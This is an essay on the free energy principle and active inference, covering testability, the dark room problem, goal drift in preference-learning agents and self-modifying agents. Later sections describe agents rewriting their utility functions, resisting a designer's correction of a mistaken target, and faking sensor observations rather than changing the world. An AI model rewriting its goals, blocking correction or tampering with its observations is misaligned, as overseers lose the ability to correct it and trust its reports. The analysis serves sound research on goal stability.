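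Removing the division was enough to prevent the collapse. The prediction reward then did no harm but had no measurable benefit. Most of these figures come from single training runs on one family of models, but the gap between 0.7% and the rest is far too large to be due to chance.

The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for the dark room argument than its title suggests. These models also had a task to do, and a small prediction reward drew them away from it only when the training method magnified that reward. But magnification alone did not produce a dark room. When Wang substituted a random reward that varied as much but that the model could not influence, performance fell by about half, and the model still completed some tasks. With rewards of this kind, the permanent collapse occurred only when the model could raise the magnified reward by its own behaviour, and not always then.

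## Whether the free energy principle can be tested

Whenever critics described a room that people would leave, supporters of the free energy principle could explain this by adding an expectation that the room failed to meet. If they can always do this, no behaviour can count against the theory. Many supporters accept that nobody could refute the principle itself, but they deny that this is a defect. Much of the disagreement arises because people use one name for three different claims.

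| Claim | What it amounts to | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The free energy principle | Anything that persists behaves as if it were minimizing a bound on its surprisal | A mistake in the proof, or real systems that break its assumptions |
| Active inference | Animals choose plans by their expected free energy | Animals that reliably choose in some other way |
| A particular model | This rat believes the food is on the left and has this target distribution | This rat's choices |

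Each claim is easier to refute than the one above it, and refuting it is only weak evidence against the claims above. If the rat turns right, a modeller can change the target and keep active inference. Refuting active inference would not refute the free energy principle either.

The claims also have different kinds of support. In 2003, Friston proposed that the visual cortex works by minimizing free energy. By 2006 he had extended this to almost everything the brain does, and by 2012 to almost everything living things do. Working models of perception supported the early proposal. The widest version rests on a mathematical argument about what it takes to persist, and a good model of vision does little to confirm it.

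### A deliberate tautology

In the 2012 conversation by Thornton and colleagues, Friston says that an agent suited to dark rooms can exist only if creatures can survive in dark rooms indefinitely. He adds, "The tautology here is deliberate," and compares it to natural selection, where an animal is here because it is fit and counts as fit because it is here. On his account, the principle is a characterization of the living things that exist, not a mechanism.

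The comparison with evolution helps him less than it might seem. Biologists have a theorem known as Hamilton's rule, which states that a gene for helping relatives spreads if

relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper

Observing animals could not refute Hamilton's rule as a statement about a mathematical model. The rule is informative about real animals because biologists can measure relatedness, benefit and cost separately, then check whether a gene for helping relatives spreads. The equivalent test of the free energy principle would be to measure what an animal expects before seeing what it does. Someone who infers that a cave fish expects darkness from the fact that it lives in a cave has not made that measurement.

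Clark, the philosopher in the conversation, worries that the principle is too accommodating. On the stronger of two readings Clark distinguishes, free energy minimization explains every feature of an agent. On the weaker one, the agent's features only evolved under that constraint, alongside many historical accidents. Clark accepts the weaker reading and leaves open, as an empirical question, how much of the human mind the principle explains directly. The distinction is helpful because the stronger reading could turn out to be false.

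Friston also describes the principle in terms of appearances in *The Physics of ‘As If’*, where he writes that the brain looks "as if" it were making sense of its inputs with a generative model. He says the phrase stands for a mathematical equivalence. He compares this to treating the moon as a sphere, which is exact for an astronomer tracking its orbit, but anyone landing there needs to know about the craters. Kirchhoff, whose book Friston was discussing, replies in *Response to Karl Friston* that explaining the brain through generative models requires idealizing it.

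Even an exact equivalence would not show that the brain makes inferences. Imagine a marble in a bowl of thick syrup that someone keeps shaking. Over a long time, the probability of finding the marble at position x is proportional to exp(−h(x)/T), where h is height and T measures the strength of the shaking. Its surprisal is therefore

−ln p(x) = h(x)/T + a constant

When the marble sinks toward the bottom, it reduces its surprisal, and the description is exact. But the marble doesn't predict anything.

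### Skinner's reinforcement and Chomsky's dilemma

Psychologists have had this argument before. B. F. Skinner, a leading behaviourist of the mid-twentieth century, hoped to explain behaviour, including speech, by reinforcement. In his typical experiment, a rat presses a bar, a food pellet drops, and the rat then presses the bar more often. Skinner defined a reinforcer, such as the food pellet, as a stimulus that strengthens the response it follows. Chomsky (1959), in *Verbal behavior by B. F. Skinner (review)*, pointed out that this definition makes Skinner's basic law, that a response grows stronger when a reinforcer follows it, a tautology.

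Chomsky objected to using the definition in ordinary life, though not in the laboratory, where an experimenter can identify the reinforcer and control when it arrives. Skinner held that someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the painting. If the person had instead said that it clashed with the wallpaper or hung too low, Skinner would have had to credit some other property. "We identify the stimulus when we hear the response," Chomsky wrote. He saw a similar problem with reinforcement. When a child imitated the sound of an aeroplane and nobody rewarded it, Skinner said that the child reinforced itself. Chomsky concluded that "reinforced by" had become a substitute for "wants" or "likes".

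Sun and Firestone see the same move in the reply that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will. This explanation is false if people make no such prediction, and trivially true if its defenders credit them with whatever prediction fits their behavior. One could equally say that people dance because they predict they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict they will do good deeds.

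The analogy is a good one, but it also suggests how to avoid the problem. An experimenter who establishes what an animal expects before observing its behaviour is in the same position as Skinner with his food pellets. The explanation is empty only if the expectation is inferred from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

Sun and Firestone also give examples that seem to contradict the theory. People who predict that they will drink too much on a night out bring less cash and ask their friends to keep an eye on them. If people acted to make their predictions come true, they would drink even more, and friends who heard the prediction would encourage them. Similarly, someone who expects their preferred candidate to lose doesn't campaign for the opponent.

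These cases count against a theory in which one distribution serves as both forecast and goal. A supporter could say that the drinker's real prediction differs from the stated one, or that it was "I will drink too much unless I prevent it", but the theory becomes trivial again if supporters can revise the prediction after the fact. They could also separate the forecast from the target, which fits the cases well but, as in the dark room debate, reintroduces something like desire.

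### What an irrefutable principle is good for

A principle can be useful even if nothing could refute it. Seth and colleagues call the free energy principle a framework and say that its value comes from the testable hypotheses it generates. They cite the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who judged research programmes by whether they keep leading to new predictions that succeed. In a 2018 interview that Sun and Firestone quote, Friston called it a "category error" to ask whether a framework is falsifiable.

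Sun and Firestone reply that one can instead ask which mental phenomena the framework helps to explain. Nobody could falsify the notion of reinforcement either, but the claim that it captures everything about human beings can be false. Supporters of free energy have made similarly sweeping claims. Seth and colleagues' defence therefore works for the framework, but not for the ambition to explain the whole mind with it.

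Lakatos's standard can also count against the principle. *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory*, a 2025 preprint, argues that the principle has produced no novel, testable predictions except ones its supporters fitted to the facts afterwards. It also describes active inference as ordinary feedback control under a new name, and calls for neuroscientists to retire the principle immediately. The claim about feedback control is too sweeping, because an agent that minimizes expected free energy will seek out an informative cue, whereas an ordinary thermostat only reacts to its readings. The objection about novelty is harder to answer, because statisticians were already choosing experiments by expected information gain in the 1950s.

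*Against predictive processing* makes similar criticisms of predictive processing, a neighbouring theory, calling it both vacuous and empirically inadequate. Both criticisms can be fair only if they apply to different claims, since a vacuous claim makes no predictions for the evidence to contradict.

A more practical objection is that people don't need the principle even if it is true. Anything that follows from it also follows from the assumptions used to prove it, so it is useful only if it makes something easier to see. For example, an engineer can use ordinary control theory to work out how a heating system will behave if its switch sticks, or if the heater can start only once an hour. Describing the system as predicting a warm room would not make the answer easier to find.

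The free energy principle is also hard to test because it is so general. It applies to everything that persists, so it can't imply anything that is true of only some of those things. A very simple organism in a perfectly uniform environment could survive without learning anything, and the principle would apply to it too. The principle alone therefore can't show that organisms must learn a model of their surroundings to minimize free energy, as supporters sometimes write. That claim needs a further assumption, and an experiment would test that assumption rather than the principle.

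Defenders often point to the principle of least action in physics, which states, roughly, that a moving object takes the path that minimizes a quantity called the action. No observed path is likely to refute this, because a physicist can find a suitable action for almost any law of motion. Physicists value the principle because the actions are simple, because it unified mechanics, and because it led to new results. A rule that every object moves so that some quantity equals seven would be just as hard to refute, but useless, since someone would have to invent a new quantity for each case.

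The comparison suggests judging a principle by its simplicity, measured as the length of the principle plus the length of everything a user must specify to apply it. The free energy principle is short, but its user has to supply a generative model, and the dark room debate showed that most of what distinguishes one animal from another goes into that model. The principle's most fruitful product so far is active inference. If Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley are right that expected free energy does not follow from the principle, then the principle deserves only part of the credit for active inference.

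### Assumptions that could fail

Evidence can still help show whether the principle applies to real systems. The standard proof makes three main assumptions. First, the system's rate of change depends only on its present state, plus random noise that is independent from one moment to the next. Second, the system settles into a steady state, with a fixed long-run distribution over its states. Third, it has a *Markov blanket*, a boundary such that, once its state is known, the inside gives no further information about the outside.

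Living things grow, age and die, so they meet the second assumption only roughly and for a time. Friston and colleagues have since developed a version based on paths through time, which doesn't assume a steady state. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* notes that critics have challenged the step from random dynamics to inference, as well as the assumptions about Markov blankets and *solenoidal flow*, a circulating motion that leaves the long-run distribution unchanged. It says these criticisms are still debated.

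Much depends on how well the results hold when the assumptions are only approximately true. Astronomers can treat a planet as a single point with little effect on its predicted orbit, but it is unclear whether the free energy principle tolerates approximation as well. Some defenders say that almost every sufficiently large system has an approximate Markov blanket. If so, the principle applies widely, but having a blanket does not distinguish an organism from a rock.

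### What active inference adds

The free energy principle relates a system's internal states only to its present surroundings. Active inference adds that an agent has beliefs about the future and chooses actions by the expected free energy of the futures it foresees. Neither claim follows from the fact that something persists, so evidence could refute active inference without refuting the principle.

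*Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) also describes the free energy principle as a mathematical construct and active inference as falsifiable. It notes recent attempts to distinguish active inference from rival theories of cognition, as well as the concern that its predictions are too similar to those of other theories for it to be falsified.

This worry is serious because a modeller who can adjust both the target and the beliefs can fit almost any series of choices. A rat that turns left may prefer what is on the left, or it may believe that the food is there. Models based on reward have the same problem. An experimenter can avoid it by fixing either the beliefs or the target first, for example by training the rat until it clearly knows where everything is, or by estimating its target in one maze and using that estimate unchanged in another.

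Once the target and the beliefs are fixed, the objectives predict different behavior. In the earlier maze example, only the agent that minimized expected free energy preferred the cue lamp to the random one. If trained animals with the same target spent as much time on the random lamp as on the cue, that would be evidence against expected free energy. Seth and colleagues argue more generally that experiments can distinguish between free-energy formulas, and they cite models that predict eye movements. But active inference has several formulas, so a supporter could respond to a bad result by switching to another.

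Evidence other than behaviour can also count for or against a theory of the brain. Klein compares theories of the brain to theories of syntax. Several theories of syntax can fit all the linguistic behaviour, but some will still be wrong about how the language faculty works. Klein recommends paying attention to the brain's tight limits on space, speed and energy. A theory that predicted every choice would still fail as an account of the brain if it required calculations that neurons could not finish in time.

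### Neurons that play Pong

In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues, including Friston, reported a well-known experiment whose design was based on the theory. They grew human and rodent neurons on an array of electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of Pong, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Electrical pulses signalled the ball's position to the neurons, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. After each hit, the neurons received a brief burst of stimulation that was always the same. After each miss, they received several seconds of pulses at random times and places. If neurons act to make their input more predictable, their activity should shift toward whatever makes the paddle hit the ball.

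The researchers reported apparent learning within five minutes, but not in control conditions. Further experiments indicated that the cultures needed structured feedback about the results of their activity to learn. The improvement from the first five minutes of play to the next fifteen was small, and even in the later period the cultures averaged only about one hit per rally.

The experiment could have refuted the hypothesis that cultured neurons change their activity to avoid unpredictable input, since the cultures might have failed to improve or played worse over time. These results would not have refuted the free energy principle, because a culture that never learns still persists, and a supporter could give it a generative model in which random pulses are not unusual. They probably would not have refuted active inference either. It is a theory of how agents choose plans, and its supporters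 could have denied that a dish of neurons is an agent.

The positive result doesn't establish the theory either. The hypothesis that neurons learn by reinforcement predicts the same improvement if the random pulses count as punishment. The random pulses also went on for much longer than the regular burst, so the two kinds of feedback differed in more than predictability. A stricter test would match them for strength and duration, and swap them for some cultures, so that a hit brought random pulses and a miss brought the regular burst. If neurons avoid unpredictable input, those cultures should learn to miss.

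### Every system has a target

The objection that the free energy principle rules nothing out also applies to target distributions in general. Hafner and colleagues concede that any system that has settled down trivially matches a target copied from its own behaviour. Their framework therefore rules something out only if one restricts the possible targets. They suggest one restriction, the hypothesis that intelligent agents use especially expressive models as targets, but leave it for others to test.

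Utility functions have the same weakness. If an observer assigns a utility of 1 to whatever a system does and 0 to everything else, the system maximizes utility. Even a rock lying on a hillside maximizes utility in this sense. If the system behaves randomly, the observer can assign every outcome the same utility, which makes any behavior optimal.

A constant utility is compatible with any behaviour, whereas a target copied from behaviour is compatible with only one distribution and so predicts that this distribution will continue. An observer can test this prediction by fixing the target in one set of conditions and then changing the conditions.

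Suppose an observer watches a rock, a room with a thermostat, and a rat during a mild week. For each, the observer finds a temperature range that it stays within for 90% of the hours, and takes that as its target. Then comes a cold week, followed by a second cold week in which the observer disconnects the room's heater and takes away the rat's nest. The results might look like this:

| System | In range, cold week | Divergence from target | In range, second cold week | Divergence from target |
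|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 10% | 1.758 | 10% | 1.758 |
| Room with thermostat | 88% | 0.002 | 5% | 1.994 |
| Rat's body | 89% | 0.001 | 86% | 0.008 |

The rock fails the test immediately because it does nothing to resist the cold. For its target to fit the cold week, the observer would have to change the target. The ordinary physics of heat already predicts the rock's temperature, so calling that temperature an inference about the temperature of the air, as the broadest reading of the free energy principle does, adds nothing to the prediction.

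The thermostat passes the first test, because a target from the mild week correctly predicts that the heater will run longer when the weather turns cold. In the second cold week, the room misses the target temperature because the thermostat has only one way to warm it. The rat can shiver, eat more, build another nest or huddle with other rats. If it reaches the same temperature in ways it did not need in the mild week, that is good evidence that the target describes something about the rat and not just the observer's records.

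Animals also complicate the test because their targets can change. An infected rat may run a fever and defend a higher body temperature. If the observer just adds a new target to fit the fever, that target is again only a record of what happened. The new target can be tested if the observer uses it to predict that the feverish rat will move to a warmer spot, because that prediction could be wrong.

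Passing this test doesn't show that a system matches a distribution rather than maximizing a reward. An observer could just as well have assumed that the rat maximizes a reward of one point for each hour in range, and used the same reward for the cold weeks. To tell the two apart, the observer would have to make it easy for the system to stay in range all the time. A reward maximizer would then increase its time in range from 90% to 100%, while a distribution matcher would stay at 90%.

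Someone who builds an agent and writes the target into it can more easily fix the target independently of the agent's behavior, because the target exists before the agent acts. Any claim that a goal is stable also requires the target to be fixed independently. If an observer inferred a heating controller's target each week from the room's temperature, the controller could never fail. When the room went cold, the observer would conclude that the controller was aiming for a cold room, and could not tell whether its goal had changed or it had fallen short of the old one.

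## Whether a goal stored as a prediction stays fixed

An agent may not keep the target its designer gave it. This risk is greatest when the goal is a prediction, because agents ordinarily revise predictions that turn out wrong. Sun and Firestone give the example of a thirsty person. According to predictive processing, this person predicts that they are drinking, then drinks to make the prediction true. But they could remove the mismatch between prediction and reality equally well by predicting that they won't drink. That may be easier than finding water, so it is unclear why they would drink instead.

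### Direction of fit

Philosophers call what is missing here a *direction of fit*. In a well-known example from Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 book *Intention*, a shopper fills a basket from a list while a detective follows and writes down everything the shopper puts in it. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the shopper should change the basket, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the detective should change the record. Desires are like the list because the world should fit them, while beliefs are like the record because they should fit the world.

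If a single prediction serves as both belief and desire, correcting the belief also changes the goal. Suppose a shopper shares one list with a detective who uses it to record what the shopper buys. If the shop has no butter, the detective crosses butter off the list, which also removes it from what the shopper is trying to buy.

Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, argue that one state can't be both a belief and a desire at once. On the predictive account, a person reaches for a mug by predicting that their hand is already there, and reflexes then move the arm to make this true. Until the hand arrives, the brain has to give little weight to signals about where the hand really is, since they would correct the prediction. But people adjust a reach when something unexpectedly disturbs it, so they must be keeping track of the hand while aiming it somewhere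 else. Yon and colleagues also point to drug addiction, in which people can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it.

Some versions of the theory separate beliefs from preferences. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) distinguish an "optimistic" version, in which favourable predictions drive action, from a "preference" version, in which the agent scores plans by expected free energy and can believe it is in one state while preferring another. They conclude that the theory cannot both explain all action and use only belief-like states. Supporters who keep only belief-like states need another way to hold the goal fixed, and they have proposed several.

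### Predictions that evidence cannot change

The simplest safeguard is to prevent some predictions from being revised. If the prediction "I drink water when I'm thirsty" can't change, a thirsty agent can remove the mismatch only by drinking.

Klein's counterexamples, which Sun and Firestone repeat, are people who learn that the water is unsafe, people keeping a religious fast, and people on hunger strike. They all go without food or water, apparently by revising a prediction that was supposed to be fixed. Exceptions could be added to the prediction, but nobody is born knowing the rules of a fast, and a prediction with enough exceptions merely describes what people do.

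Junker and colleagues present Klein's argument as a dilemma. Predictions must be unrevisable to explain why people act, but revisable to explain how people learn that an action is no longer worthwhile. A special rule could allow the prediction "I drink when I'm thirsty" to be revised only when the water is bad, but this rule couldn't be ordinary Bayesian updating. Under Bayesian updating, a long spell of thirst without water would count as evidence against the prediction and weaken the goal just when the agent most needed it.

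These cases count against fixed predictions about actions more than against fixed targets for outcomes. Someone who wants to be hydrated and healthy can stop drinking from a contaminated well without changing either aim, because only their belief about the well has changed. People who fast usually still want water, which suggests that another goal has outweighed the desire to drink without erasing it. But an agent with fixed targets for outcomes needs a separate, revisable model of which actions lead to them, so the safeguard succeeds by bringing back the distinction between belief and desire.

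### Confidence as a safeguard

A more flexible proposal relies on precision, the confidence attached to a prediction. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) describes an emerging reply to the problem of desire, based on the idea that the brain prioritizes certain predictions over others. If the agent holds a prediction with enough confidence, contrary evidence barely changes it, and the agent instead acts to make it come true.

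Suppose a heating controller expects a room to be at 20 degrees, and its thermometer reads 14. A Bayesian agent combines the two in proportion to their precision. If the expectation has 99 times the precision of a reading, the result is

(99 × 20 + 1 × 14) / 100 = 19.94 degrees

The goal has hardly moved, but if this number is also the controller's belief about the room's temperature, that belief barely reflects the cold, and the controller would plan very little heating. Yon and colleagues make the same point when they call precision zero-sum, meaning that putting more weight on a prediction leaves less for the evidence that could correct it.

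High precision only delays the change. After 99 readings of 14 degrees, the evidence has as much weight as the original expectation, and the controller expects 17 degrees.

Van de Cruys and colleagues accept that goals can change. They describe the direction of fit as a "constant negotiation" that depends on how confident the agent is that it can reach the expected state by acting. In their example, a child who sees herself as a "math whiz" learns that she isn't very good at mathematics and lowers her expectation, which then functions as a belief rather than a goal. Fisher and Hohwy give the similar example of an amateur who expects to become a professional athlete, and write that reality "will soon enough crush that dream".

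This is believable as psychology, and giving up an impossible goal can be sensible, but it is a poor safeguard. The child could have responded to the same evidence by studying harder. If falling short makes an agent less confident that it can succeed, and lower confidence makes it give up the goal, then difficult goals are most at risk.

Van de Cruys and colleagues give two further replies. The first is that predictions about the body's position are especially well placed to trigger movement. This may explain how an arm moves, but not why someone pursues a degree for four years. The second is that expectations about when to act and when to revise are themselves part of the agent's model, but evidence could change these expectations too.

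Precision and preference also have different effects in simulation. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) compares agents that give more weight to signals from their bodies, which is a change in precision, with agents that give more weight to their preferences about their bodies. Precision affects what evidence an agent receives and how it uses it, whereas the outcomes it seeks depend on its preferences. So a designer can't assume that making an agent pay closer attention to its hunger will strengthen its preference for eating.

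### How counting moves a target

An agent usually learns a probability distribution by counting. It starts with some imaginary observations of each outcome, adds one to an outcome's count whenever that outcome occurs, and divides each count by the total to estimate its probability. The starting counts define a *Dirichlet prior*. Larger starting counts represent more confidence, so each new observation changes the estimates less.

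If an agent learns its *target* this way, the target moves toward whatever the agent often experiences. Suppose a controller begins with a target of 0.9 for comfortable hours, and then its heater breaks, so that every hour is cold:

| Starting counts, comfortable and cold | Target after 1 day | After 14 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 0.265 | 0.026 | 0.004 |
| 900 and 100 | 0.879 | 0.674 | 0.285 |
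| 90,000 and 10,000 | 0.900 | 0.897 | 0.881 |

With the smallest counts, the controller's goal has mostly shifted away from a comfortable room by the second day. When someone repairs the heater after two weeks, the controller will aim for a room that is cold 97% of the time.

The lower rows resemble another proposed safeguard, a layered model in which deep expectations change much more slowly than shallow ones. Van de Cruys and colleagues suggest that some deep predictions about the body's condition have high precision from birth. A controller with such layers could adjust quickly to the weather while its expected room temperature changed very slowly. Two weeks of abnormal temperatures would then have little effect on the goal, but a long enough period would still shift any layer that learns.

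According to *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, an agent learns when it changes more easily than the world does, and reshapes the world when the world changes more easily, as walkers wear a path across the grass in a park. In the paper's simulations, though, the agent heads for a destination that the researchers chose in advance. The agent's expectations about the ground can change, and in some runs the ground does too, but the destination stays the same. If the destination were as easy to change as those expectations, a world that resisted change strongly enough would change it as well.

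A target can drift even if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the heater works perfectly, and the controller makes each hour comfortable with exactly the target probability, then adds that hour to its counts. If the counts start at 9 comfortable hours and 1 chilly hour, a few chilly hours early on lower the target, which makes further chilly hours more likely. The target eventually settles at a random value, which has a 13% probability of being below 0.8.

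A small, regular fault is worse because it always shifts the target in the same direction. If one in twenty attempts to warm the room fails and the controller doesn't allow for this, its target falls on average from 0.90 to about 0.64 in a year, then continues toward zero more and more slowly. At any time, the controller is missing its current target by only 5%, so someone who monitored only its divergence from that target would see little wrong.

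### When a gloomy forecast becomes a goal

If forecasts and goals are the same thing, evidence can create a goal as well as erase one. Sun and Firestone's examples of pessimistic predictions matter for goal stability for this reason. In one, the theory implies that a drinker who expects to drink too much will drink more as a result. In another, someone who expects a stock market crash feels no urge to cause one.

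Evidence can also entrench a goal. Fisher and Hohwy say that beliefs tend to gain precision as evidence accumulates, so new observations change them less unless conditions become volatile. This helps preserve a good goal learned from experience, but it also makes a bad one that the agent picked up early harder to dislodge.

### Agents that learn what they prefer

Two research groups, both including Friston, have built agents that learn their own targets. In *Active inference: demystified and compared*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) used a frozen lake of nine squares, with a Frisbee on one and a hole in another. An episode ended when the agent reached either, and reaching the Frisbee scored 100.

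They first gave the agent fixed preferences, for a positive score and against a negative one, and compared it with an agent that had no preferences and with a reinforcement learner that kept track of its own uncertainty. In one version of the lake, the Frisbee and the hole stayed put. In the other, they swapped places five times in 500 episodes. The average scores over 200 trials were:

| Agent | Fixed lake | Changing lake |
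|---|---|---|
| Active inference, fixed preferences | 99.88 | 98.90 |
| Active inference, no preferences | 50.03 | 50.22 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.76 | 64.39 |

The agent with fixed preferences recovered from each swap after a single episode. It revised its belief about where the Frisbee was, but its preference for the Frisbee didn't change. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less informative because only the active inference agent had an explicit belief about which of the two layouts it was in.

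The researchers then removed the preferences and let the agent learn them by counting outcomes, with a starting count of one for each. They ran this version ten times for each of two kinds of outcome. Agents came to prefer whichever outcome they kept reaching, the hole or the Frisbee. In ten more runs, the agent also had to learn which squares led to which observations, so at first every square was worth visiting. After five episodes, the agent went straight to the hole, which the researchers describe as if it had concluded that it enjoys being in holes.

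They don't regard this as a failure, because on their account an active inference agent succeeds if it learns a consistent way of behaving and keeps to it. By that standard, its goal was arguably stable throughout. Suppose the only outcomes are the hole and the Frisbee, each with a starting count of one. The counting rule gives four holes in a row a probability of 1/5, and four Frisbees in a row the same probability. With a fair coin toss for each episode, each of these runs would have a probability of 1/16. The rule is therefore equivalent to a fixed target over whole runs that favours habits of any kind, so the goal's stability doesn't help someone who wants the agent to reach the Frisbee.

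*Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to larger worlds and to agents built from neural networks. Each agent first learned a model of its world by exploring. The researchers then froze that model, so later changes in behaviour could come only from the agent's preferences. The preferences started out uniform, and the agent updated them after every episode by adding what it had just experienced to its counts.

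On a 16-by-16 frozen lake, they varied how often the map changed and followed the agents for 50 episodes, with 10 repetitions. To measure exploration, they compared how far an agent's paths differed from one episode to the next. Agents that learned preferences over hidden states behaved as follows:

- *The map never changed.* The agents kept to a small part of the lake and became more and more confident that they preferred it.
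- *The map changed every 20 steps.* The agents explored most, often travelling far from where they started.
- *The map changed at every step.* The agents went directly to one of two favoured locations, whatever the map looked like.

Agents that learned preferences over reward signals mostly came to favour neutral tiles. These tiles covered most of the map, and the agents had learned to prefer what was common rather than what was valuable.

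In the other world, a small three-dimensional room with coloured floor tiles and grey walls, the agents learned to prefer looking at the walls. Those that started next to a wall stayed there. The researchers attribute this to how quickly views of the wall accumulated, the small number of possible states, and a model that predicted the room well. These agents had in effect made their own dark room, even though they planned with expected free energy, which rewards information.

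Sajid, Tigas and colleagues write that without a reward, the designer loses the only clear way to control the agent, so the method would be unsuitable for a self-driving car unless the preferences were established under supervision. They also tested agents that discarded counts they had accumulated. Forgetting kept these agents exploring instead of drifting toward a habit, but it didn't give them a goal that a designer had chosen.

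These simulations were small, and both groups chose to start from flat preferences, so early experience determined almost everything. Larger starting counts would have slowed the drift, but its direction follows from the counting rule and doesn't depend on the lake or the room.

### Agents that can rewrite their own target

An agent's target drifts whether or not the agent plans for it. An agent that can edit its own software could also change its target deliberately, and a sufficiently capable one may discover this.

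Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied this possibility for agents that maximize a utility function. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Whether it does so depends on which utility function it uses to judge the future:

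| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Who it expects to act later | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Its present or its edited self | Rewrites its goal |
| Ignorant | The present one | Its present self | May edit itself by accident |
| Realistic | The present one | Its edited self | Keeps its goal |

If u_t is the utility function at step t, h_t is everything that has happened up to then, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1, the two most important scores are

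hedonistic: E[ u_{t+1}(h_t) + γ × u_{t+2}(h_{t+1}) + … ]

realistic: E[ u_t(h_t) + γ × u_t(h_{t+1}) + … ]

The hedonistic agent can replace its utility function with one that makes every term equal to 1. This gives it the highest possible total, 1 / (1 − γ), however badly it plays chess. The realistic agent foresees that changing its utility function would leave it with no reason to win, so it would lose games. It evaluates those losses with its current utility function, and therefore doesn't make the change.

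*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier proof that an agent won't change its utility function, assuming it edits itself only when doing so is a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues proved that this assumption is unnecessary, because even a realistic agent that breaks ties arbitrarily makes only edits that leave its later choices optimal by its original goal. They assume that the agent knows what each edit would do, and their proof covers changes to the goal but not to the evidence that reaches the agent.

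A distribution matcher faces the same choice. Suppose the controller has a target of 0.9, but its heater is so weak that it can make only half of all hours comfortable. If it stops heating, a tenth of the hours are comfortable anyway. It could go on trying, or it could change its target to 0.1 and switch off:

| Choice | Comfortable hours | Divergence from present target | Divergence from the target it will then have |
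|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the target and heat | 50% | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| Change the target to 0.1 and stop heating | 10% | 1.758 | 0 |

A controller that evaluates future outcomes against its present target keeps heating, while one that evaluates them against its future target switches off. The idea of matching a distribution gives no reason to prefer the first controller. "Minimize divergence" is ambiguous in the same way as "maximize utility", so the designer has to specify whether the present or future target counts.

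The same choice arises for agents that learn their targets, because experience slowly changes the target. If the agent judges outcomes by its present target, it has reason to avoid experiences that would change that target, or to switch off the learning. If it judges them by its future divergence from whatever target it has then, it has reason to seek experiences that will teach it a target that is easy to match.

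### The same target, judged at different times

Even if a matcher's target stays unchanged, its later choices may not follow its earlier plan. Suppose the agent with the 50/50 target for left and right chooses only once. Its best plan is to toss a coin and go whichever way the coin indicates. The coin comes up left. If the agent now scores its options again, going left for certain has a divergence of 0.693, but tossing the coin again has a divergence of zero. So it tosses again, and by the same reasoning it never stops.

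A reward maximizer doesn't have this problem, because it will toss a coin only if both results have the same expected reward. The matcher's difficulty comes from the entropy term. An agent that foresaw the problem would have reason to force its later self to follow the coin's result, even though that later self has the same target. The proof by Everitt and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a utility that adds up over time.

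The remedy is to define the target over whole runs and to judge what remains in light of what has already happened. The divergence of a whole run then splits into two parts:

KL(whole run) = KL(first part) + the average of KL(the rest, given the first part)

Reducing the remaining divergence therefore never conflicts with the original plan. If the target has exactly one cool hour in ten and the first nine were comfortable, the target gives a cool final hour a probability of 1. If the target includes the coin, it can specify left after heads and right after tails, so the agent has no reason to toss again. The agent still has to remember what has happened so far.

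### Which designs keep their goals

Three of the four conditions for a stable goal can now be compared across designs. The remaining condition is that the goal keeps referring to the same thing in the world. This depends on whether the target describes the room or the thermometer, which none of these designs determines.

| Design | Does evidence leave the goal alone? | Is the agent free of reasons to alter it? | Do later choices serve it? |
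|---|---|---|---|
| One distribution for forecasts and goals | No, though high precision delays the change | No, since altering it removes the error | No |
| Separate target, learned by counting | No | No | No |
| Separate fixed target, judged by future divergence | Yes | No | Only until the agent rewrites it |
| Separate fixed target, judged afresh at each step | Yes | Not entirely, since it may want to bind its later self | Not always |
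| Separate fixed target over whole runs, judged by the present target | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last design meets all three conditions, and it does so by treating forecasts and goals as different things, much as a realistic reward maximizer does.

It also shares that agent's main drawback. Everitt and colleagues warn that if the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to change it. Suppose a designer accidentally swaps the two probabilities, so that the controller aims for comfort in only 10% of hours. Once it achieves this, its divergence is zero. If the householder corrects the target, the room will be comfortable 90% of the time, a divergence of 1.758 nats from the mistaken target. The same penalty kept the correct controller from adopting an easier goal, and here it gives the controller a reason to block the correction.

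Letting the agent learn its goal from people may help, but the learning has to be part of the goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that if learning means replacing one utility function with another, a realistic agent will have an incentive to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. A controller could instead have a fixed target of 90% comfort at whatever temperature the householder prefers. A complaint about the heat would then change the controller's belief about how to meet the target, but not the target.

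*Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes work in which an agent learns its preferences from simulations of an expert. Because any outcomes the agent counts are the expert's, its own failures don't lower its standards, though the expert's failures might.

A goal that refers to the householder's preferences also raises a new version of the question of whose judgement counts. If the target is whatever temperature the householder will prefer next winter, a controller with a weak heater could meet it by persuading the householder to like the cold.

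## Faking the observations instead of changing the world

A heating controller that can neither warm the room nor persuade the householder to like the cold can still warm the thermometer. This leaves the target exactly as the designer wrote it, so safeguards that keep the target fixed don't help. The argument that a distribution matcher would tamper with its sensors has three premises:

1. *The target describes observations.* It specifies how often the thermometer should read "comfortable", not how often the room should be comfortable.
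2. *The agent can control the channel that delivers those observations.*
3. *Faking the observations costs less than changing the world*, or gets closer to the target.

If all three hold, faking is the agent's best plan by its own standard.

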